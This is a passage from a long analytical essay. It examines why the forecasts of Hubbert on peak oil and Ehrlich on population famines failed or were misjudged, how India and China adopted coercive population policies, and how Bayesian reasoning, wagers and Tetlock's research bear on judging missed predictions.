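Deming thinks Hubbert's forecast of the 1970 peak in US oil production was a lucky hit that people mistook for confirmation of his method. Hubbert had conceded since 1941 that a production curve could have more than one maximum, so in Deming's view a forecast from a single curve had "little to no predictive validity". Deming adds that a bell curve doesn't necessarily mean a resource is running out. Production of anthracite coal in Pennsylvania followed one closely, but plenty of coal remains, and output fell because demand did. Even Ohio, Hubbert's model case, produced more oil in 2019 than at its 1890s peak.

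Deming also blames Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert belonged to the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy in place of markets and prices. This may help explain why his model leaves out prices, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. That has to be judged by comparing the model with actual oil production.

Deming is right that a second cycle was possible and that Hubbert knew it, but he goes too far when he concludes that the single curve could predict almost nothing. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that a decline would begin within about fourteen years, and it did, lasting for decades. His opponents' record is less impressive than Deming implies. By the end of 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher case but less than half of the 590 billion that McKelvey had thought conservative. The best judge so far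 may be Richard Gonzalez, who wrote in 1957 that 150 to 200 billion would prove too low and cited the Interior Department's figure of 300 billion. At the current rate, the country will pass 300 billion in the mid-2030s.

Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil, the kind that flows into an ordinary well, and that its production followed his forecast much more closely. This defense has merit, because his reserve figures covered only oil that the techniques of 1956 could extract. He also said explicitly that a peak would not soon leave the country without liquid fuel, because other fossil fuels could supply it. The long decline after 1970 occurred when producers relied mostly on ordinary wells, and a new technique ended it.

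But this reply defends the forecast in a way that makes it less useful. A government planning for a shortage needs to know whether there will be enough fuel, regardless of the type of rock it comes from. Hubbert also treated the limit as more than a temporary feature of 1950s engineering. In 1967, when other experts were suggesting that the country might have three to five times the oil already discovered, he still held that the recoverable total would not exceed 200 billion barrels.

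### Attention without a strategy

Peak oil came closest to becoming government policy under Jimmy Carter. In April 1977 the *New York Times* columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that it was "very new" for the US government to accept Hubbert's thesis as a premise. Two weeks later Carter told the nation that oil and gas were "simply running out", an idea Hubbert had been careful not to endorse. Carter also said that world production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years, and he wanted Americans to use less. McKelvey, by then the director of the Geological Survey, resigned under pressure, effective January 1978.

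Hubbert's forecast influenced at least what the president said and who ran the agency. But after the 1973 embargo, Carter had enough reason to call for conservation even without Hubbert. The influence also did not last, and officials had to start again when the question returned in the 2000s.

*Peaking of World Oil Production* (Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, 2005), commissioned by a Department of Energy laboratory and published in February 2005, was the most serious official treatment peak oil ever received. Hirsch and colleagues offered no new date for the peak, but estimated that preparing for it would take a decade or more of intense effort. They concluded that if governments waited for the peak before starting a crash programme, the world would be seriously short of liquid fuel for two decades or longer.

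A follow-up summary, Resilience's *The Mitigation of the Peaking of World Oil Production*, framed the issue as risk management. It argued that the date would always be inexact, so discussion should focus on the consequences of being wrong. Preparing too early might waste some money, while preparing too late would do extreme damage everywhere.

This is a better argument than a confident date, and it doesn't depend on Hubbert's curve. But it applies equally well every year, so an official who accepted it in 2005 could not have told when the insurance had become too expensive. A crash programme begun that year would have delivered costly substitute fuels into a decade of rapidly growing American supply. On 20 April 2020, early in the pandemic, traders briefly paid others to take their oil.

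Congress soon heard about the Hirsch report. In 2005 Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican from Maryland, had an hour to speak in the House. He began his speech, *Peak Oil*, by holding up the report and explaining that a government agency had paid for it. That year he founded the Congressional Peak Oil Caucus with Tom Udall, a Democrat. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest. It can publicise a problem but cannot pass bills or spend money.

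Two years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the government's preparations in *Crude Oil* (2007). It warned that an imminent peak followed by a sharp decline could cause a worldwide recession. It also reported the Department of Energy's projection that new transport technologies could displace up to 34% of US oil consumption between 2025 and 2030, if engineers could overcome the obstacles. But thirty years after Carter's speech, GAO found no coordinated federal strategy for reducing the uncertainty about the peak's date or softening its consequences, and it recommended developing one.

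### Followers who prepared alone

Peak oil also had a substantial following outside government. In *National Decline as the End of the World*, Schneider-Mayerson (2013) estimated that between 2005 and 2010 more than 200,000 Americans came to believe that scarce oil would soon bring down industrial society, a much more drastic claim than Hubbert's. Most were white, male and liberal. He surveyed about 1,600 people in two rounds, observed the movement for three years, and found that its members had turned to private solutions instead of collective political action.

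Many took the threat seriously. *Peak Oil* (2017), Frank Kaminski's review in Resilience of Schneider-Mayerson's later book, reports that nearly 75% of survey respondents had stockpiled goods, 53% drove less, 32% had bought more efficient cars and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing. The respondents read two peak oil blogs, one by a writer who predicted collapse and one by a psychologist who counselled people frightened of it, so they were probably more committed than most. Still, few of them tried to organise, though people who will change careers over a forecast might be expected to write to their representatives about it.

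Schneider-Mayerson gives several reasons. Followers mostly met online. They expected national governments to cope badly with scarce oil and small local enterprises to do better. Americans of all parties had also come to think of citizenship in private, individual terms. He partly blames disaster films too, reporting that 78% of his respondents had seen *Independence Day*. That is weak evidence, since the film was an enormous hit and many people who saw it never stockpiled anything.

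Kaminski, who shares the movement's beliefs, rejects the explanation based on films. He thinks followers avoided politics because they had concluded, rightly in his view, that nobody could prevent the decline. This seems the more convincing account of their motives, whether or not they were right, because people who are certain of collapse have no reason to ask a government to prevent it. Hirsch and his colleagues did want government action, but the people most alarmed about oil were buying land and tinned food, and put little pressure on Congress to act on the report.

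### Why the movement faded

Schneider-Mayerson dates the peak oil movement from 2004 to 2011. Missed deadlines explain less of its decline than one might expect. The date Campbell and Laherrère forecast was already near when most followers joined, and Hubbert's forecast for the US still looked accurate in 2011, because output did not pass its 1970 level until 2018. The movement had also failed to influence policy before it declined. In 2007, when GAO found no federal strategy for peak oil, US production was still falling, as Hubbert had predicted.

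Oil prices explain the movement's rise well. GAO attributed the renewed interest in peak oil to production running near capacity and pushing up prices. Matthew Simmons, a banker who expected a peak, bet the journalist John Tierney that prices would rise much further. But prices are a weaker explanation for the movement's end. Crude cost far more in 2011 than in 2004, and the price did not collapse until late 2014. The movement had already ended by then, though cheap oil may have prevented a revival.

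American production had begun to rise by 2011, and this probably mattered more. High prices were paying for drilling that brought new oil to market, as economists had always said they would, so they no longer looked like proof that the oil fields were running out. Schneider-Mayerson, however, thinks the movement expressed a wider fear of national decline, and that followers took failed wars and the recession almost literally for the end of the world. If so, their worry about oil was partly a worry about other things, and news about oil would have had only a limited effect on whether people joined the movement or lost heart.

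The peak oil movement's lack of a political programme best explains why so little of it remained afterwards. It had no statute to defend and no agency whose staff would keep working on the problem after the public lost interest. Deming expects a future shortage to revive the theory for a while. Its supporters would again have to build their case for action almost from nothing.

### The separate forecast of peak demand

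A newer forecast, peak oil demand, is that the world will want less oil as drivers and industries switch to electricity, while plenty stays in the ground. Blum reports a projection that this will happen by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrial governments, publishes several scenarios. Its November 2026 outlook puts demand in 2035 at just over 101 million barrels a day under governments' stated policies, and at 97 million if they respond to the Iran war by electrifying faster, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Trump administration and the oil industry want the agency to concentrate on oil, gas and coal. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, threatened in 2025 to leave the IEA unless it changed, and repeated the threat in September 2026, as Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports. The United States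 provides about a quarter of the agency's funding. Since 2025 the agency's main scenarios have again included one based only on policies already in force, which, as Evans (2026), in *IEA*, points out, amounts to assuming that governments abandon all their other plans. The timing doesn't prove that American pressure brought the scenario back. But the shortage predicted by the original peak oil forecast would make oil owners' reserves more valuable, while falling demand would make them less valuable, which may be why the newer forecast has met so much more resistance.

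## How a warning gained official backing: the population bomb

Ehrlich's forecast failed sooner than Hubbert's and by a much wider margin, yet several governments carried out policies close to those he recommended. Most had begun doing so before his book appeared.

### What Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich (1968) based his argument in *The Population Bomb* on doubling times. A population growing by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, because the people it adds have children too. He put the world's doubling time at 37 years and that of poor countries at 20 to 35. A country whose population doubles in 25 years needs twice the food, roads, power and doctors by then to keep living standards from falling.

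Ehrlich thought food production was already falling behind population growth. The UN's food agency found that, after two years of bad harvests, people had on average 2% less to eat in 1966. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India that year. Ehrlich knew that the 1967 harvest was much better, and he mentioned new varieties of wheat and rice, but he thought it was too early to judge them. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did.

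Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios for the next fifteen years, which he called "possibilities, not predictions". Two involve nuclear war. In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, and perhaps half a billion people starve. He made no such disclaimer on his opening page, where he stated the coming famines as fact.

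Ehrlich had little faith in family planning, because it helps couples have as many children as they want, and most couples in poor countries wanted large families. He proposed a federal Department of Population and Environment and a tax system that penalised parents. Each of a couple's first two children would add $600 to their taxable income, and each later child would add $1,200. He also wanted luxury taxes on cribs and nappies, prizes for childless marriages, and lotteries open only to the childless. He exempted the poor from most of the penalties. He favoured compulsion if voluntary methods failed, and he wanted the United States to use its power to push other countries into population control.

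### What happened instead

Charles Mann, in Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, cites the economist Stephen Devereux's count of four to five million deaths from starvation in the 1970s, mostly due to war. If the "hundreds of millions" Ehrlich predicted means at least 200 million, his figure was at least 40 times too high.

Ehrlich had predicted a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but it fell. A defender could point out that famine counts leave out chronic malnutrition. The historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation in 2018, estimated that malnutrition killed about 8,500 young children a day. The toll was surely higher in the 1970s, but that kind of hunger was already widespread when Ehrlich wrote.

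India was his main example. He quoted one expert, Raymond Ewell, who expected India to add 200 million people in thirteen years and couldn't see how the country would feed them by 1980. Ewell was nearly right about the population growth. Another expert, Louis Bean, thought India's grain harvest had peaked at 93 to 95 million tons, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. Official Indian figures put the harvest at about 108 million tons in 1970–71 and above 130 million by the end of the decade.

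Much of the increase came from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice grown with irrigation and fertiliser. Traditional wheat is tall, and when heavily fertilised it falls over under the weight of its grain. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who worked in Mexico with Rockefeller Foundation money, developed short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could hold up a heavier crop. India imported 18,000 tons of the seed in 1966, two years before Ehrlich's book came out, so the book can't have prevented the famine by frightening India into changing its farming. Ehrlich expected farming that relied on pesticides to backfire eventually, and Hoff notes that scientists still warn of this.

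By Mann's figures, about one person in four was hungry when the book appeared and about one in ten fifty years later, although the world's population had more than doubled. Birth rates also fell further than Ehrlich expected. By UN estimates, women worldwide had about five children each in 1968 and have little more than two today. Rates fell in many countries that never used compulsion, so he was also wrong to assume that couples would keep wanting large families unless governments pressed them.

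### Official population control before 1968

Officials had blamed famine on Indian birth rates long before Ehrlich did. Origins' *Population Bomb* quotes the British viceroy Lord Dufferin doing so in 1888, though there is no evidence that India's population was growing unusually fast then.

In 1952 India became the first country to adopt a national family planning programme, on a tiny budget. That year John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in New York, and it and the Ford Foundation were soon sending money and advisers to Asia. In 1958 the demographers Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover gave governments an economic argument for lower birth rates. Using India as their case, they argued that a country with fewer children to feed and school could invest more and would have a higher income per head. Ehrlich's title had also been used before, on a 1954 pamphlet from a fund run by the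 businessman Hugh Moore, which distributed more than two million copies over the years.

The US government took up the subject later. In 1959 President Eisenhower refused to make birth control part of foreign aid. Lyndon Johnson told the United Nations in June 1965 that less than five dollars invested in population control was worth a hundred invested in economic growth. When India's monsoon failed that year and again in 1966, he released American wheat in small instalments, a policy known as the "short tether". Johnson mainly wanted India to invest in farming and stop criticising the war in Vietnam, but his officials also pressed for faster work on birth control. In 1966 Congress told the president to consider a country's efforts to deal with population growth when granting food aid, and in 1967 it reserved $35 million for population programmes abroad.

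Officials were already debating birth control when Ehrlich wrote The Population Bomb. He spent several pages attacking Catholic witnesses who had testified to a Senate subcommittee about a birth control bill, one of them in March 1966. He took one of his harshest ideas from an Indian minister, who had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought the United States should have encouraged the plan and offered helicopters and doctors.

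The book appeared in May 1968, and no major newspaper reviewed it for four months, according to Smithsonian magazine. Ehrlich became famous only in February 1970, when he first appeared on *The Tonight Show*. Richard Nixon had already asked Congress for a commission on population growth in July 1969, so Ehrlich's celebrity can't explain that request. In 1970 Congress also voted money for voluntary family planning in the United States, the approach Ehrlich had called a failure. No US government adopted the child taxes, prizes or department he proposed.

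Ehrlich told Mann that the book's main effect was to make population control an "acceptable" subject for public argument. The evidence supports this modest claim. Hoff agrees that the book made room for radical views, but he thinks its effect was brief and may have harmed the population movement.

### India, 1975–77

Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her younger son Sanjay became one of the most powerful people in India, though he held no government post. In 1976 he began bulldozing Delhi's slums, and he played a crucial part in the sterilisation drive, according to *Birth Control*, The New York Sun's review of *Fatal Misconception*, Matthew Connelly's history of the population control movement.

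Many Indian states withheld water, electricity, ration cards, medical care and pay rises from people who had not been sterilised. Teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not had the operation. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in one year, and the Shah Commission, the official inquiry held afterwards, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, said that India was moving "at long last" to address its population problem effectively.

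Historians who have studied the sterilisation campaign find its causes mostly inside India and in the aid programmes of the previous two decades. Williams, in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, concludes from the commission's archive that the government cared so much about birth control during the Emergency because Gandhi had promised to abolish poverty. Officials saw sterilisation as a technical way to do that, she argues, because experts had long treated population control as a condition of development. Gyan Prakash, who draws on Connelly in Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, adds that the programme and the coercion both predated the Emergency, and that the aim of limiting the size of Indian families began as a global project.

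Neither account depends on Ehrlich's influence. Indian officials also knew the case against him. At a UN conference in Bucharest in 1974, the health minister, Karan Singh, said that development was the best contraceptive. In the national policy he issued two years later, he said that India could not wait for development to bring the birth rate down.

### China and the missile scientist

*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that China began compulsory population control under Mao Zedong, about ten years before the one-child policy of 1980, which is often treated as its start. Mao had complained in 1957 that China planned its production of cloth and steel but not of people, and suggested a ministry of birth control. In 1971 the government set targets for population growth. Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and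 stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and harassed those who became pregnant without permission. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, which is at least 70% of the whole decline up to 2015.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has given the fullest account of why China's leaders wanted a limit of one child. Greenhalgh (2003) traced the policy's core ideas to Western science, and above all to the Club of Rome, though American commentators usually blamed a repressive communist regime. The club, an international group of businessmen, officials and scientists, published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model in which population, farming, industry, pollution and raw materials affected one another. It concluded,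 in Marketplace's (2010) summary, that if consumption and population kept growing at current rates, the world would reach its limits within a century.

Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist, carried this approach to China. His powerful patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao's science adviser, according to a review of Greenhalgh's work quoted in UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). In 1978 Song attended a Helsinki congress of control engineers, who work out how to steer a machine to a target. *The Limits to Growth* had impressed many of them. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) describes how Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work over the next two years and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one.

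His group treated China's population as something to steer. China already had nearly a billion people, and they chose as their target an "optimal" population of 700 million or less by about 2080. They then calculated how many children each woman could have for the country to reach it, and the answer was close to one. With one child per couple, each generation is about half the size of the one before, so the population drops quickly once the older generations die. If couples had two, the population would have kept growing for decades because so many Chinese were young, and would then have levelled off far above the target.

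The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the population target, much as Hubbert's date depended on his estimate of total recoverable oil. Nobody in 1980 could know how many people Chinese farms and factories would support a century later.

Whyte and his co-authors give Song a smaller role than Greenhalgh does. They point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted faster growth in income per head, and that the record of the decision is still unclear. On their account, Song supplied a scientific-sounding justification for something the leaders already wanted. Greenhalgh thinks Song and a few other aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policy, in the words of the publisher of her book *Just One Child*. She and Whyte's group disagree about whether the leaders would have gone so far without him. On both accounts,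 *The Limits to Growth* is a much more likely source than Ehrlich, whose work is at most among the other Western "doomsday writings" that Whyte and his co-authors mention.

The policy caused enormous suffering and, at first, little change in fertility. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. From 1984, the government allowed most rural couples a second child if their first was a girl, and fertility fluctuated for most of the decade before falling again.

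### Who gained and who paid

To test for elite capture, we compare the original claim with the official version and ask who benefited from the changes.

| | Ehrlich's plan for the United States | India, 1975–77 | China from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Famine and ecological ruin | Poverty | Slow growth in income per head; too many people by 2080 |
| Remedy | Taxes and prizes, then compulsion if they failed | Sterilisation quotas, with public services withheld | One child for most couples, enforced by abortion and sterilisation |
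| Who bore the cost | Better-off parents of large families | Mostly the poor | Women, and rural families above all |
| Who gained | Nobody, since no government adopted it | Sanjay Gandhi and officials who met their quotas | Leaders who had promised growth; Song; the birth-planning agency |

In both countries, the immediate danger of famine gave way to a long-term economic aim that suited the people in charge. Marketplace, citing Greenhalgh's book, reports that Deng needed to raise living standards to secure his legitimacy. Song became a state councillor. Lower-level Chinese officials who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion or their job, and in Egypt, Pakistan and South Korea, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted. Both groups therefore had reason to pursue the numbers regardless of the effect on patients.

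The clearest sign of capture is a statistic that Chinese officials used to defend the one-child policy. In the late 1990s China's birth-planning commission sponsored a study of how many births its work had prevented. The researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the projected and actual births as births prevented. This gave 338 million since 1970. Over the next ten years the starting date moved to 1980 and the total grew to 400 million, so the one-child policy was credited with the much larger decline in birth rates that came before it.

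Whyte, Wang and Cai checked the study against 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 and no compulsory limits on births. By 1998 these countries averaged about 22 births per thousand people, while the extended line implied more than 28 for China. An agency whose budget depended on the policy had therefore measured the policy's results against a birth rate that China would probably never have had. The policy lasted until the end of 2015, and the government now pays parents to have children.

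Capture doesn't clear Ehrlich of responsibility. Indian officials did change the remedy, since his American scheme spared the poor and India's fell mainly on them. But he had endorsed compulsion in advance, abroad as well as at home. Mann reports that Ehrlich did not feel responsible for the abuses because he had never advocated brutality. Yet it is hard to see how any government could have forced millions of people to have surgery without brutality.

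### How the influence ended

Indian voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, partly because of the sterilisations. The number of operations fell below a million the following year. Her successors renamed family planning "family welfare" but kept sterilisation. Health workers shifted from sterilising men to sterilising women, who had less power to refuse, and kept working to targets until the mid-1990s.

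Hoff thinks several political changes pushed the issue aside in the United States. After the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in *Roe v. Wade*, opponents of abortion came to distrust any talk of reducing births. Reports of forced abortions in China helped them discredit voluntary programmes too. As immigration rose, white liberals who worried about population risked accusations of racism. By the late 1970s, people on both sides were worrying about too few young workers rather than too many.

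Economists also changed their minds. Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages correct themselves. When a material runs short, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes, and the material often ends up cheaper than before. A larger population has more people to invent those substitutes. Simon also won a bet with Ehrlich about metal prices. His argument works well for copper and wheat, which have owners and prices, but badly for the atmosphere, which people can pollute without paying.

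At the 1984 UN population conference in Mexico City, Ronald Reagan's delegation declared that population growth was in itself neutral and blamed poverty on state control of the economy. This was close to Simon's view. Ten years earlier, the United States had taken the opposite position and urged poorer countries to set targets, which many refused to do. By 1984 many of those countries wanted help with family planning. The delegation also announced that the United States would stop funding foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion.

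Ten years later, in Cairo, 179 governments agreed to base population policy on women's health, education and rights, and rejected coercion. Women's groups had spent years campaigning for this. One of their main texts, Betsy Hartmann's *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* (1987), exposed population programmes that treated women as a means of reaching a target.

Probably only a small part of this happened because the famines had not come. Simon was more persuasive because he could point to full granaries, and without him the Americans in Mexico City would have had a weaker case. But the Americans withheld money over abortion, and Indian voters were angry about what the police and doctors had done. The women who campaigned before Cairo would have opposed forced sterilisation even if Ehrlich had been right about food. China introduced its strictest policy in 1980, just as the 1970s ended without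 the famines Ehrlich had predicted.

### The reassessments of 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026) calls him "spectacularly wrong" but says his work helped to popularise a panic about population that influenced policymakers, including those behind coercive programmes in India and China. He did help to popularise the panic, but the article goes too far when it adds that he and his book "fundamentally changed the world", since the main programmes had other sources.

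Vox also reports that Ehrlich said India could never feed 200 million more people. In the book, Ehrlich was quoting Ewell with approval, and Ewell thought India might manage it by 1990 or 2000. Ehrlich's critics, like Fukuyama's, sometimes attack a cruder claim than the one he published, though the published claim was also wrong.

Ehrlich's defenders mostly credit him with raising subjects that others avoided. Nater says he played a major role in launching the population movement. That is fair if it means the mass movement, with its members and local campaigns, but foundations and aid officials had already been working on population for more than a decade. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) describes him as a scientist who believed that scientists had a responsibility to speak out. Admirers quoted in MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* credit him with bringing forward the debates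 on climate change and the loss of species. That claim is easier to defend than his famine forecast, since he was writing about carbon dioxide and pesticides in 1968.

Another tribute, World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), praises him for sponsoring the first course on international hunger and for emphasising a dramatic rise in the number of hungry people during his lifetime. Mann's rough shares suggest that the number has fallen since the book appeared, from nearly 900 million (a quarter of the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968) to 760 million (a tenth of the 7.6 billion alive in 2018).

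Population Connection, a group Paul Ehrlich co-founded, defends him against the charge of racism. As a student, he led sit-ins to desegregate restaurants in Kansas, and he later co-wrote a book against the idea of biological race. But in 2018 he admitted that *The Population Bomb* "needed more on women's rights". Governments meeting in Cairo had made those rights the basis of population policy in 1994.

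## What a failed prediction shows, and what it does not

Ehrlich named a decade, Hubbert named two possible years and Fukuyama named no date, so the same stretch of history provides very different evidence against each prediction.

### What each kind of claim rules out

A dated prediction fails if the deadline passes without the predicted event. On his opening page, Ehrlich predicted enormous famines in the 1970s, and they did not happen.

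A conditional prediction fails only if its condition holds and the predicted outcome doesn't follow, so it rules out much less than an unconditional one. Malthus, for example, argued that if population grows exponentially and the food supply grows by only a fixed amount each year, population must eventually reach the most that the food supply can support. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), accepts this logic but rejects the premises. Britain's population was growing fast in Malthus's day because death rates had begun to fall and birth rates had not yet followed. Malthus treated this phase as permanent, but every society that has gone through it has done so only once.

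If a prediction has no date, its failure to come true in a given year doesn't refute it. Forecasters sometimes switch from a dated claim to an undated one without saying so. Someone who replaces "in the 1970s" with "sooner or later" once the decade is over is defending a new claim, which events in the 1970s could not have tested.

### How far a missed deadline should change the odds

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening by a certain date under one theory and a 10% chance under a rival theory. If the date passes without the event, that outcome had a 20% chance under the first theory and a 90% chance under the rival. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our odds on the first theory against the rival by the ratio of those chances, 20/90 or 2/9. If the event had happened, we would have multiplied the odds by 80/10, or 8.

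| Confidence in the first theory beforehand | After a miss | After a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 89% |
| 90% | 67% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.9% |

Somebody who was undecided should now think the first theory is probably wrong. But somebody who was 99% sure of it can reasonably remain 96% sure after the missed deadline, so a believer who barely changes their mind after one failure isn't necessarily irrational. Repeated failures are harder to dismiss. If believers set a new deadline with the same probabilities and the prediction fails again, the undecided person's confidence should fall below 5%, and the believer's to 83%.

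A cautious forecaster loses less credibility when a prediction fails. If the first theory had implied only a 30% chance of the event, an undecided person's confidence in the theory would have fallen from 50% to 44% when the event didn't happen.

The calculation applies to the theories as their authors stated them. "Population growth will outrun the food supply" is a broader claim than "it will do so by 1980", so the absence of the predicted famine in the 1970s was weaker evidence against it. How much weaker depends on how likely such a famine would have been in that decade if the broader claim were true.

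### Two bets on prices

In 1980 Simon offered to settle the argument about scarcity with a bet that the price of any raw material would not rise, and he let his opponents choose the material. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put a notional $200 into each metal and agreed to compare the prices, after inflation, ten years later. The loser would pay the change in the total price. It fell by 58%, in a decade when the world gained more than 800 million people, and Ehrlich's group paid Simon $576.07. According to *Luck or Insight?*, published on HumanProgress, a site sympathetic to Simon, he had first proposed a stake of $10,000 and then cut it to $1,000.

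The terms favoured Ehrlich's side in one respect, because his group could lose at most $1,000 while Simon could have lost far more. *Better lucky than good*, an analysis by financial economists, treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon profited if the metals became cheaper. Their prices could fall only to zero but could rise without limit.

Simon's victory became a standard story in environmental economics textbooks. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked whether he had simply picked a good decade. They reran the bet with the same five metals over all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of 25-year bets. The 1980s were among the 15 worst ten-year periods for him, and the decade from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

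This shows that the starting date mattered a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that metals were becoming scarcer. Neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods cover only about ten separate decades. An earlier paper by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. The average gain can also mislead, because a price that doubles in one period and halves in the next has an average gain of 25% even though it ends where it began.

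In August 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, Simmons bet Tierney $5,000 that the price would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney admits in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010) that he knew little about Saudi oil and was following Simon's rule of betting against pessimists. Simon's widow, Rita, took half of Tierney's side of the bet. Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 when the recession hit. The 2010 average was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died in August 2010, and his colleagues conceded the bet.

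If Simmons had bet only on whether the price would rise, as in Simon's bet, he would have won by $6 a barrel. Commentators would then have drawn the opposite lesson from the same belief about oil and the same events. Instead, he bet that the price would triple, apparently at even odds, according to Econlib. Such a bet makes sense only to someone who thinks he will probably win. The result is therefore strong evidence against his confidence in a tripling, but much weaker evidence against the idea that oil was getting harder to find.

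Both bets used price as a proxy for scarcity, but prices also respond to recessions, cartels, wars and speculators. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that a price shows how scarce a resource is relative to others, not its absolute scarcity. The metals also had little to do with food, the subject of Ehrlich's most famous forecast.

A bet on a proxy settles who was right about the proxy and discourages people from revising their forecasts afterwards, but its value as evidence for the theory behind a forecast depends on how differently the two sides' theories predicted the price. Suppose Simon's theory made a fall in metal prices 70% likely, and Ehrlich's still made it 40% likely because prices change for so many other reasons. Simon's win then multiplies the odds in his favour by 70/40, which takes an undecided person from 50% to 64%. Ten such independent wins would multiply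 the odds by about 270, but Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a second bet.

### Disasters averted, and disasters that were never coming

A deadline can also pass without disaster because people heeded the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it repeatedly, until CFC production had almost stopped. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

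The year-2000 computer bug is a harder case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted blackouts and bank failures. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and rewriting software, and there were only scattered faults when the date changed. One of the worst was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

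Three kinds of evidence help distinguish a disaster that was averted from one that was never going to happen. The first is whether anyone observed the harm, or at least its mechanism at work, before the remedy took effect. The second is whether the remedy reached the cause in time. The third is whether places or periods with less of the remedy fared worse.

Measurements support the ozone warning. Scientists recorded the damage before the treaty and the fall in chlorine after it. There was also a small natural experiment in the 2010s, when factories in eastern China resumed making one of the banned gases. The gas's decline in the atmosphere slowed, then sped up again once they stopped.

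The year-2000 bug was a real fault, as the Sheffield hospital found, and programmers fixed a great deal of software before the deadline. But countries that had spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems. Some of them were using software that American and British firms had already repaired, so the comparison understates how much the repairs helped. The repairs probably prevented many expensive failures, but the collapse some people predicted probably would not have happened even without them.

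A warning can defeat itself, by prompting people to prevent what it predicts, only if it allows that action might work. Ehrlich's famine forecast fails the test because he had said the famines would come whatever anyone did, and because India was importing the new wheat before his book appeared.

### How forecasters defend a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes this as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting. Collins explains, in a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that Tetlock typically gave an expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert then divided ten points among them by how likely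 each seemed. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident.

He also tested whether experts learned from their mistakes. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to work out from their answers how much each expert should change their mind after a wrong prediction. Most of those who had been wrong changed their minds much less than that.

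Tetlock catalogued the defences forecasters gave when their predictions failed. The investment research site CXO Advisory lists three in its summary of his book: the forecast was only off on timing, it was a close call, or the forecaster had bad luck. Tetlock's full list also includes the defences that an outside shock upset the forecast and that the mistake was the right one to make.

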